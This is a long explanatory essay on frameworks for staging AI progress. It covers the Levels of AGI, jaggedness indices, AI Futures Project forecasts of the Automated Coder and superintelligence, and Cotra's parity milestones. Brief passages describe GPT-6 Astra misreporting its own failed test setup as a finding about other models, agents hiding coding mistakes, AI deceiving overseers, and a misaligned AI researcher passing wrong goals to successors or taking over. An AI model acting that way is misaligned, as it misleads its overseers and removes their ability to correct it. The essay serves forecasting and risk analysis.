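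That makes it hard to assign a level in advance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore define each level by an AI's potential to cause the change, since nobody can be sure beforehand that it will. But a capable general system might have the potential to cause all three levels of change. Levels can be hard to assign even in hindsight. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask why steam power led to a larger transformation than electricity did, and leave the question to future research. Historians also disagree about whether steam was the main cause of the industrial revolution, because a cluster of technologies contributed to it.

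The levels also do not have to arrive in order. A sudden technical advance might bring radical change without a smaller transformation first to serve as a warning. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that whether a smaller transformation would come first is underexplored, and they recommend preparing for both possibilities.

### Playing through the levels

Gruetzemacher has also helped run a game, Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, and race to reach the top level, radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

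They concluded that AI can badly destabilise the world before anyone reaches the top level. Spying and cyberattacks were common, and players sometimes used military force, mostly over Taiwan, whose factories make many of the chips that AI needs. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time. A bloc that was clearly losing often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system.

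That last pattern matters for a scheme based on social change. A war to prevent deployment would happen before the AI had any effect on society, so it would fall in an earlier stage than the transformation, even though people started the war because they expected that transformation.

The games are better evidence about how people might react than about what AI will do, because the designers decided how the technology would progress. They also built the game around a race, so it isn't surprising that races happened, and the findings come from the recollections of three facilitators. Still, the players were free to cooperate, and the facilitators report that players found this difficult and usually managed it only when governments stepped in.

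### Levels of AGI

The third scheme grades what an AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, rates an AI on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is the range of tasks it can do that well. The researchers wanted levels like the standard ones for self-driving cars, which give engineers and regulators a common language.

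| Level | Performance | Example among narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

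"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent and literate in it. A general system gets the same labels if it performs at the corresponding level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical work doesn't count. Morris and colleagues use "AGI" for general systems at every level, so they called the ChatGPT of 2023 "emerging AGI". Competent AGI is closer to what most people mean by the term, and superhuman AGI is superintelligence.

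Morris and colleagues expect the risks to change as AI moves up the levels. Below expert AGI, most of the danger comes from how people use AI. At the expert level, AI can replace workers in more and more industries. The risk of human extinction arises mainly at the virtuoso and superhuman levels, where an AI might deceive the people in charge of it. Some risks shrink, such as the danger from badly done work, because an expert system makes fewer mistakes than a competent one. The risk of international conflict depends partly on how fast AI advances, because it might move up a level faster than diplomats and regulators can respond.

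The risk an AI poses depends on its abilities and on how much independence people choose to give it. Morris and colleagues therefore add levels of autonomy, and for each level they list the abilities that would probably make it practical and examples of the new risks it brings.

| Role of the AI | Ability that probably allows it | New risks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: a person controls the task | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disrupted industries |
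| Consultant: the AI does substantial work when asked | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| Collaborator: person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| Expert: the AI leads and a person guides | Expert AGI | Mass unemployment, widespread loss of purpose |
| Agent: the AI works on its own | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

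This improves on ranking AI by ability alone. If people used a virtuoso AI only as a consultant, the risks in the last row might come much later than the ability, or never. A government could then delay a risk by restricting how people use AI, even if it couldn't slow the technology.

The last row has not held up well, however. In 2023, Morris and colleagues wrote that AI could not yet support autonomous personal assistants, and that doing so would probably take virtuoso AGI. People now use agents for programming and security work, although Genewein and colleagues judge that current models fall short even of competent AGI. Morris and colleagues could reply that these agents don't qualify, because they define a fully autonomous AI as one that can behave safely without constant supervision and knows when to consult a person. But misalignment is most worrying when people give independence to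 a system that doesn't meet this definition, so putting misalignment in the last row makes it look more distant than it is.

### Uneven abilities

Today's systems are much better at some tasks than at others, which researchers call jaggedness. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which kept proposing invalid positions during a task about chess endgames. It is extremely good at writing code and had already loaded software that could have checked the positions, but it repeated the failed strategy. A person with the same programming ability would probably have tried something else.

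Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this unevenness. To show how far a model is above or below people on a task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. They cap the result at three in either direction so that one extreme result doesn't outweigh the rest. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks, so a model that beat people by the same margin on every task would score zero. They illustrate the index with two Gemini models, using a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

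| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above average | 1.02 below average | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above average | 0.47 above average | 0.91 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in about the top 3 percent at mathematics and the bottom 16 percent at the puzzles. On the 2023 scale, it was an expert at mathematics and less than competent at the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro was almost a virtuoso at mathematics and competent at the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to show that AI in general is becoming more even, and Morris, Altman and colleagues offer the numbers only to show how the method works. The cap on scores could also hide a danger, because a model ten standard deviations better than people at breaking into computers would get the same score as one three standard deviations better.

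Uneven abilities are a serious problem for staging because a system's overall level depends on its weaknesses, while the danger often depends on its strengths. An AI could remain "emerging" for years because it is bad at visual puzzles, yet be good enough at chemistry to help someone make a weapon. A government that waited for competent AGI before preparing for chemical weapons would therefore be relying on the wrong measure. *Levels of AGI* warns that an AI might learn a great deal of chemical engineering before it learns to reason well about ethics, and recommends that developers publish each model's mix of levels.

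Later work has moved away from giving each system a single level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality separately, using five levels based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied the tasks are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares such measures, explains that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating every system as either narrow or general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), presented as a follow-up to *Levels of AGI*, proposes testing a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social understanding, and reporting all ten results as a profile.

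Burnell and colleagues also change the comparison group, from adults skilled at the task to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This standard is usually easier to meet, since an AI could know more law than half of such adults and less than almost every lawyer. So far they have published the method with invented profiles. They say that good tests are lacking for attention, learning, social understanding and an AI's awareness of its own thinking, and that nobody has yet shown how weakness in one faculty affects performance in real work. A profile describes an uneven system better than a level does, but identifying the system's stage also requires deciding which abilities matter for which risk.

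The top of the scale has also changed. In 2023, an AI had to outperform every individual to count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues would require it to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They fix the year so that the standard doesn't rise as people get better tools. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Some dangers associated with superintelligence could therefore come with AGI or before it, if they depend on only a few abilities.

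### Cheaper AI at the same level

Even a perfect measure of ability would miss some changes in risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that to transform society, a general technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions. How far it spreads depends heavily on price. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

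The trend might slow, and cheaper AI would help defenders as well as attackers. More advanced systems might also need so much more computing power that the best AI stays expensive. But if the estimate is roughly right, most individuals in ten years could afford a dangerous use of AI that only governments and the largest companies can afford today, even if AI does not move up a level by then.

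## What if the stages follow the automation of AI research?

Companies that build AI now use AI to help build the next generation. The more of that work AI can do, the sooner the next generation may arrive, along with any danger that depends on it. Some forecasters therefore define the stages of AI development by how much AI research the systems can do. They also explain how one stage leads to the next, which lets them estimate when each stage will start and how long it will last.

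### From a date to an interval

Davidson took an early step in this direction in 2023 with the Full Takeoff Model, which replaced a single date for advanced AI with an interval that starts when AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and ends when it can do all of them. A risk can then arise early or late in the interval, and a longer interval would give people more time to learn from the early problems before the late ones arrive.

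As the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, Davidson split AI research into many tasks, covering both software and hardware, and estimated how much more "effective compute" AI would need to go from doing 20 percent of them to doing all of them. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a company that doubles both has four times as much. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the research, which speeds up progress and raises effective compute further. But software improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The time between 20 percent and 100 percent is short if AI needs little extra effective compute to get there, or if the feedback is strong enough to supply it quickly.

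The model predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's original settings. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The percentages don't show which tasks come first. If the first 20 percent are mostly office work, unemployment might rise long before AI research speeds up. If they are mostly programming, research might speed up while most office workers keep their jobs. The AI Futures Project avoids this ambiguity by naming the work that AI has to take over at each step.

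### Five milestones

The project's model, published in December 2025, tracks five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All the coding at a company building AGI | With no human coders, the company would code as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | All AI research | It can replace the coders, and its research judgement matches that of the company's best researcher |
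| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI research, far better than anyone | Its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top experts | It could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
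| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, far better than the best people | Its lead over the best person is twice the best person's lead over the median professional |

The model measures these leads in standard deviations. Suppose a company's best researcher is 2.5 standard deviations above its median researcher. A Superintelligent AI Researcher would then be 7.5 above the median, which is further than any human researcher is likely to get.

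The tests also limit how much computing power the AI may use. An Automated Coder may use only 5 percent of the company's total, so an AI that could do all the coding but needed more than that wouldn't count. This makes the milestones more useful for predicting what happens next than a scale that measures ability alone, because an AI that takes too much computing power to use can't speed up research.

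The definition of TED-AI is looser about how much computing power the AI can use. The AI has to be able to do any 10 percent of the remote jobs using half of the country's AI computing power. At that rate, all of the computing power would cover only 20 percent of the jobs. TED-AI could therefore exist for some time before there were enough chips to replace most remote workers, let alone other workers.

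The Automated Coder and the two researcher milestones concern only AI research. To forecast TED-AI and superintelligence, the model converts skill at AI research into general ability, a step the AI Futures Project describes as very rough. Many of the worst risks depend on abilities outside AI research, such as persuasion, biology or military strategy, so the forecasts are least reliable for the milestones that matter most to those risks.

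### How one stage leads to the next

The model has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all the coding. The December version forecast when this would happen using the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a person would take to do the coding tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. The forecasters extended the trend until it reached a length that seemed to imply full automation.

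They then adjusted it in both directions. Shortages of chips, energy or investors might slow growth in computing power and delay the milestone. It might come sooner if AI is already speeding up research, or if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The project thinks doublings must eventually get easier, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches.

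An Automated Coder still needs people to decide what to build. In the second stage, AI develops research taste, which is skill at choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Fast coding already lets a company set up more experiments, and it learns more from each one as the AI's taste improves. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research as a whole, how good the AI's taste is when coding is first automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

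The third stage begins once AI does all the research. From then on, the AI's own improvement drives progress. Good ideas become harder to find, but each generation of AI has better research taste, which makes it better at finding them. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, and better taste alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

The total time depends heavily on whether each doubling is faster or slower than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 70 percent as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 13 months. If each takes 20 percent longer instead, ten doublings take almost nine years. The 20 percent figure is the median case in the December model when only taste improves. But successive doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and 17 percent of the simulations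 were at least as fast as the 70 percent case. In practice, computing power would also keep growing, so even the slow case could lead to superintelligence once enough chips were available.

### Forecasting from the coding speed-up

In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project proposed extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, a measure its forecasters preferred to the time horizon. Nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

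The simplest version of the method has three inputs, and Kokotajlo's median estimates for them were:

- AI makes coding 2 times as fast today.
- An Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times.
- The excess over 1 doubles every 5 months.

The forecasters track the excess because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The excess is 1 today and has to reach 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 doublings at 5 months each take 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028. In general:

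months remaining = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up today − 1))

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Months remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 21 |
| Speed-up today | 1.04 times | 44 |
| Speed-up today | 1.7 times | 24 |
| Speed-up today | 4 times | 13 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | 42 |
| Speed-up needed | 32 times | 25 |
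| Speed-up needed | 100 times | 33 |

The speed-up needed is in principle the least certain input, but its effect is fairly small: raising it from 20 to 100 adds only about a year. The doubling time matters more, since doubling it doubles the time to the milestone. The present speed-up matters most if it is close to 1. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Errors in two inputs can also compound. A speed-up of 1.04 with a doubling time of 10 months puts the milestone more than seven years away, compared with nine months for a speed-up of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months.

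The evidence for the doubling time is thin. Anthropic surveyed its employees about AI models released seven months apart, and their estimates of the speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later model was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers. The two surveys are also hard to compare, because the earlier figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this would not distort the doubling time much if they exaggerated the excess by the same proportion each time.

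A reader of the August update raised the more basic problem that a speed-up can't show when people become unnecessary. If AI does 95 percent of a company's coding instantly and people do the remaining 5 percent, the company codes 20 times as fast, but its coding would stop if it fired its programmers. The full model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task, which seems likely. But that doesn't establish whether AI will take over the last tasks when coding is 20 times as fast or 200 times as fast.

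Despite these problems, the method has the advantage that people can check it along the way. If Kokotajlo's estimates are right, the speed-up should reach 3 times in January 2027, 5 times in June 2027 and 9 times in November 2027. A speed-up still near 2 in mid-2027 would be strong evidence against the forecast.

The forecasters also extrapolated the revenue of AI companies, which gave dates similar to those from the coding speed-up and the time horizon. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence. The agreement is less impressive because many of the inputs are guesses by the same few people, not measurements. The project acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

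### How the forecasts have moved

The same organisation's forecasts have changed by years within months, mostly because it rethought its model rather than because of anything AI had done. Its earlier model, built for a scenario called *AI 2027*, put a slightly more demanding coding milestone in January 2027. With median inputs from Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the December 2025 model put that milestone in December 2031. About two of those five extra years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automatic. Slower growth in computing power and staff added one year, and including the computing power needed for experiments added another. New estimates of the other inputs, mostly about the time-horizon trend, accounted for the rest.

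The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts earlier instead. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

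The medians moved only slightly earlier in August. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, gave a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. His version of the model had given 70 percent and almost 90 percent, which seemed overconfident. The project's Q3.5 update forecasts even faster progress, with AI surpassing the best human AI researchers in 2027. On that forecast, AI would take over all of AI research before the date when the simple August calculation has it taking over the coding.

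The forecasters are less sure about what happens afterwards. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder, and a 60 percent chance that it would arrive within three years. The model had given 26 and 43 percent. Lifland raised them mainly because the model left out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy, which might let AI progress continue when software research alone would have stalled. (Cotra's six milestones, based on AI's independence from human labour, do include this.)

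The August version made very fast takeoffs less likely by accounting for the time a company needs to train a new system before it can use a discovery. The model had previously assumed that discoveries improve AI at once. Halstead made adjustments that could lengthen or shorten the period between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. Halstead gave a 25 percent chance that this period would last at least six months, even if the model produced a shorter one, to allow for steps that nobody can hurry. Halstead also capped the period at two, five or ten years in many of the simulations to allow for the automation of hardware.

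All the forecasts since August assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't predict when the milestones will happen if governments or companies decide to slow down. Before August, the forecasters were inconsistent about this. Some explicitly made the same assumption, while the project's published notes implied the opposite.

A deliberate slowdown is plausible. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had already paused some of its training work while it strengthened security after an incident involving its AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). More pauses of this kind would push back the dates above.

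### How much research AI does now

The best public data on automated AI research comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which compares how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help in March and in October.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

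In October, the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. By this measure, the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is fast, but possibly slower than the doubling time of four to five months that Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred from METR's tests.

The agents' success rate also varied by task, from 79 percent at monitoring training runs to 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. An Automated Coder has to do all the coding, so the 25 percent figure is more relevant to that milestone than the 79 percent.

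These rates partly reflect what researchers ask the agents to do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks people delegate. But researchers who trust their agents more might also give them harder problems, which would hide some of the progress.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the data counts against the forecasts. He says benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while work inside companies is much messier. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, but the gap between benchmarks and real work is large. Redwood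 Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing software projects that would take a person months or years, when the result is easy to check. But OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that take a person an afternoon.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a smaller test on its own work. Its staff gave AI models tasks they regularly do themselves, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October round met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that takes judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent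 of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings. Epoch's work is a small sample and differs from building AI models, but the weaknesses are mostly in research taste, the focus of the model's second stage.

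OpenAI's researchers had a similar view of their own agents. The company asked them who came up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining, the initial and largest phase of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Infobae reports that another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

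There is also some evidence that AI already has good research taste. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement. Those tasks had verifiable answers, while many of Epoch's did not. How long the second stage lasts may depend on whether skill at verifiable tasks carries over to tasks without verifiable answers.

### Measuring the speed of research

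Success rates and surveys of programmers measure parts of the research process, but a forecaster would most like to know whether AI is making AI improve faster. The evidence on that is mixed. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. Kokotajlo's August estimates implied that AI would be speeding up coding by about 2.5 times by then. Research as a whole should speed up less than coding, so METR's estimate fits the forecast reasonably well.

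Between May and October 2026, the amount of work that agents did for each OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold, but the results of the research changed less. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and OpenAI runs an internal version. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's progress since August 2025 was 16.4 points a year, against Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 percent higher.

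The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and most of the increase in agents' work came near the end. A model that OpenAI releases in October also depends on research from months earlier, so the effect of the extra work may not have shown up yet. But if AI research is becoming much faster, the index should start to rise more steeply during 2027. If it doesn't, either the extra work has little value or something else is limiting the research.

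### The bottleneck objection

Many researchers doubt that automating parts of AI research will lead to an explosion, because progress also depends on things that AI can't easily speed up. For example, programmers on a project might spend half the time writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding 20 times as fast, the project still takes 52.5 percent of its former time, so it goes only about 1.9 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

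Computing power is the most important of these limits. Researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips, and a company that gained a million AI researchers would have no more chips than before. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects computing power to become a bigger constraint as others disappear, and that it expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up more of its researchers' time.

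The AI Futures Project accepts much of this objection. In its model, improvements in coding matter less as a company runs short of computing power for experiments. But it argues that better research taste makes better use of the same chips. If a good researcher learns as much from one experiment as a mediocre researcher learns from five, an AI with better taste can speed up progress fivefold without new hardware. Lifland adds that a company with almost unlimited labour could turn to research that needs more thought and fewer experiments. Automation might also speed up chip production, though probably not in the first few months.

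A survey at OpenAI offers some indirect evidence about how scarce computing power is now. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. Nobody should have offered that much computing power if it were already the only thing that mattered. But the questions were hypothetical, and researchers who value agents may still need people.

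The reply depends on taste continuing to improve, so a limit on taste would be more serious. AI has made rapid progress mainly on tasks where it can check its answers, and the value of a research direction may take months to become clear. Kokotajlo responds that critics of AI have pointed to one supposed limit after another over the past decade, and developers have overcome nearly all of them. He takes two remaining limits seriously: AI's inability to keep learning on the job and its need for far more data than people require. He thinks AI might automate research without overcoming either, and that automated research would then overcome both. Developers' track record is a good reason not to assume that a limit is permanent, but it is much weaker evidence about whether overcoming one will take six months or six years, which affects how long the stage lasts.

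Halstead suggests that companies might face a different bottleneck if they cannot trust their AI. If an agent writes excellent code but sometimes hides its mistakes, people have to keep checking it, and the speed-up stops growing. Misalignment would then delay the Automated Coder and give companies a commercial reason to work on at least the kinds of misalignment they can detect.

New evidence may not settle these disagreements in time to be useful. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected to learn little about the speed of takeoff over the following year, and thought that disputes about how to model it mattered more than better estimates of the inputs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology drew a similar lesson in its January 2026 report on an expert workshop. Because the participants had different assumptions about how AI research works, they could look at the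 same progress and still disagree about whether an explosion was coming. For instance, someone who expects a bottleneck in the last 5 percent of research has no reason to change their mind when AI automates the first 80 percent.

### Which risks move?

This scheme most affects the risks that need superintelligence, such as an AI overpowering every government at once. If the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028 and superintelligence follows within a year, these risks arrive by May 2029. They would still come last in the order, but a funder couldn't treat them as distant. On Lifland's December odds, a three-year safety research programme that started when the Automated Coder arrived would have a 60 percent chance of finishing after superintelligence arrived.

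If research stalls for lack of computing power or research taste, the same risks remain in the late stages. For many years, AI might be able to do nearly all coding but still depend on people to direct research. Cyberattacks would probably be the most urgent danger then, because breaking into computers takes many of the same skills as programming. Governments would have time to respond to early attacks before facing anything more powerful.

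Mass unemployment is less closely tied to these milestones. Programmers at the leading companies could lose their jobs at the first one, but most other workers do things that an Automated Coder can't. Even after TED-AI, employers would need enough chips, and time to reorganise their firms. In a fast takeoff, superintelligence could therefore arrive before mass unemployment, which would reverse the usual order.

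Loss of control might also begin earlier than the scheme suggests. A Superhuman AI Researcher would do all of a company's AI research, presumably including the research meant to keep later systems safe. If it had the wrong goals, it could pass them on to its successors while people still believed they were in charge. That would be a point of no return before superintelligence, and before any change in employment or economic growth. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full self-improvement safely.

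Outsiders would find it hard to tell when that stage had begun, since the relevant events happen inside a few companies. A government can measure unemployment itself, but it relies on companies to report how much of their research AI is doing. OpenAI has called for laws that require AI companies to publish such figures. Without those figures, a government that planned its precautions around these milestones might not learn that one had passed until the company released its next model.

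## What if the stages follow AI's independence from human labour?

An AI that did all of a company's research would still depend on people to make its chips and run its power stations, and it would eventually stop running without them. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has proposed milestones based on this dependence. She considers how much a given industry's output would fall if every human worker disappeared.

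### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In 2026, Cotra set out the milestones in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She wanted exact definitions because they matter more as the expected date of powerful AI gets closer. If someone expects it within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

In every major industry so far, removing the people would cost 100 percent of the output. A modern farm has far better equipment than a medieval one, but without people its tractors and combine harvesters would just sit there. Cotra names three points at which this changes:

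- Adequacy is the first point at which an industry could produce anything at all without people, so the loss is below 100 percent.
- Parity is the first point at which losing the AI would cost more output than losing the people.
- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would raise output.

The two losses don't have to add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farmers who gave up their machines would probably lose well over 90 percent of their output, and the machines would produce nothing without farmers. In the invented figures below, people and AI working together always produce 100 units.

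| Stage | People alone | AI alone | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 50 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Adequacy | 40 | 2 | 98% | 60% |
| Parity | 25 | 30 | 70% | 75% |
| Supremacy | 1 | 105 | None (output rises by 5%) | 99% |

Parity therefore depends on whether AI alone would produce more than people alone would. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder is much the same test, applied only to coding.

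Chess has already passed supremacy. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers alone. A person with a computer can still draw against another computer, but only by accepting every move their own computer suggests, so the person adds cost without improving the play.

AI can reach parity while an industry still depends heavily on people. Suppose people and AI together produce 20 times as much as people could alone. AI alone would then reach parity at 5 percent of the combined output, and firing everyone would still cut output by 95 percent. Cotra had earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent. She describes this as somewhat beyond parity, but in this example AI alone would have to become 15 times as productive to get there from parity.

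### The six milestones

Cotra applies the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. She focuses on these two because she expects them to set the pace for every other industry. Production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, chip factories and their equipment, and power plants. Redwood Research reports her median dates for the two parity milestones, and the other entries in the table follow her account of the sequence.

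| Milestone | Cotra's estimate, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research adequacy | Within a couple of years |
| Research parity | Early 2030 |
| Research supremacy | Within a year of research parity |
| Production adequacy | Between research supremacy and production parity |
| Production parity | Mid-2032 |
| Production supremacy | After production parity |

When she wrote, Cotra thought AI had probably not reached research adequacy. She expected that if agents replaced all the human researchers, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because agents could already work for long periods, start other agents and leave notes for one another. Tens of thousands of them might still advance the field a little over several years, even if they wrote terrible code.

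She expects a couple more years of improvement to bring parity. AI companies would then in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, which she thinks would speed up progress enough to bring supremacy within another year. This step is uncertain because parity, by definition, means only that the AI researchers would achieve as much alone as the thousands of people would. They might reach that level because there are so many of them, even if most of their work is poor. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that limits on how much work can happen in parallel could delay runaway progress, even with millions of virtual researchers.

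Cotra expects the AI that comes out of this research to learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making semiconductors, from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

By production supremacy, human involvement would make it harder to achieve any physical goal whose success an outside observer could judge, such as launching a rocket or blowing something up. Every country would depend on a fully automated military, and Cotra thinks AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

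Redwood Research's median forecasts are later, at early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for production parity. Its production test is harder because it also requires AI to reach parity at winning wars. Redwood Research uses the AI of 2020 as its baseline, so parity means a company would do better to fire its people than to go back to 2020's systems.

It also warns against subtracting one median from another to estimate a stage's length. Suppose reaching research parity takes one year with 60 percent probability and ten years otherwise, and the step from there to production parity has the same odds. The median for each step is one year, but both steps are short only 36 percent of the time, so the median for the two together is 11 years. Subtracting the medians would suggest a ten-year gap, although the median gap is one year. In Redwood Research's actual forecast, the medians for research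 parity and for AI that matches top experts at all remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but Redwood Research expects the second to follow the first in about 1.75 years. The gap of nearly two and a half years between Cotra's parity dates probably overstates the time between those events for the same reason.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic found that people still controlled the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a response reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

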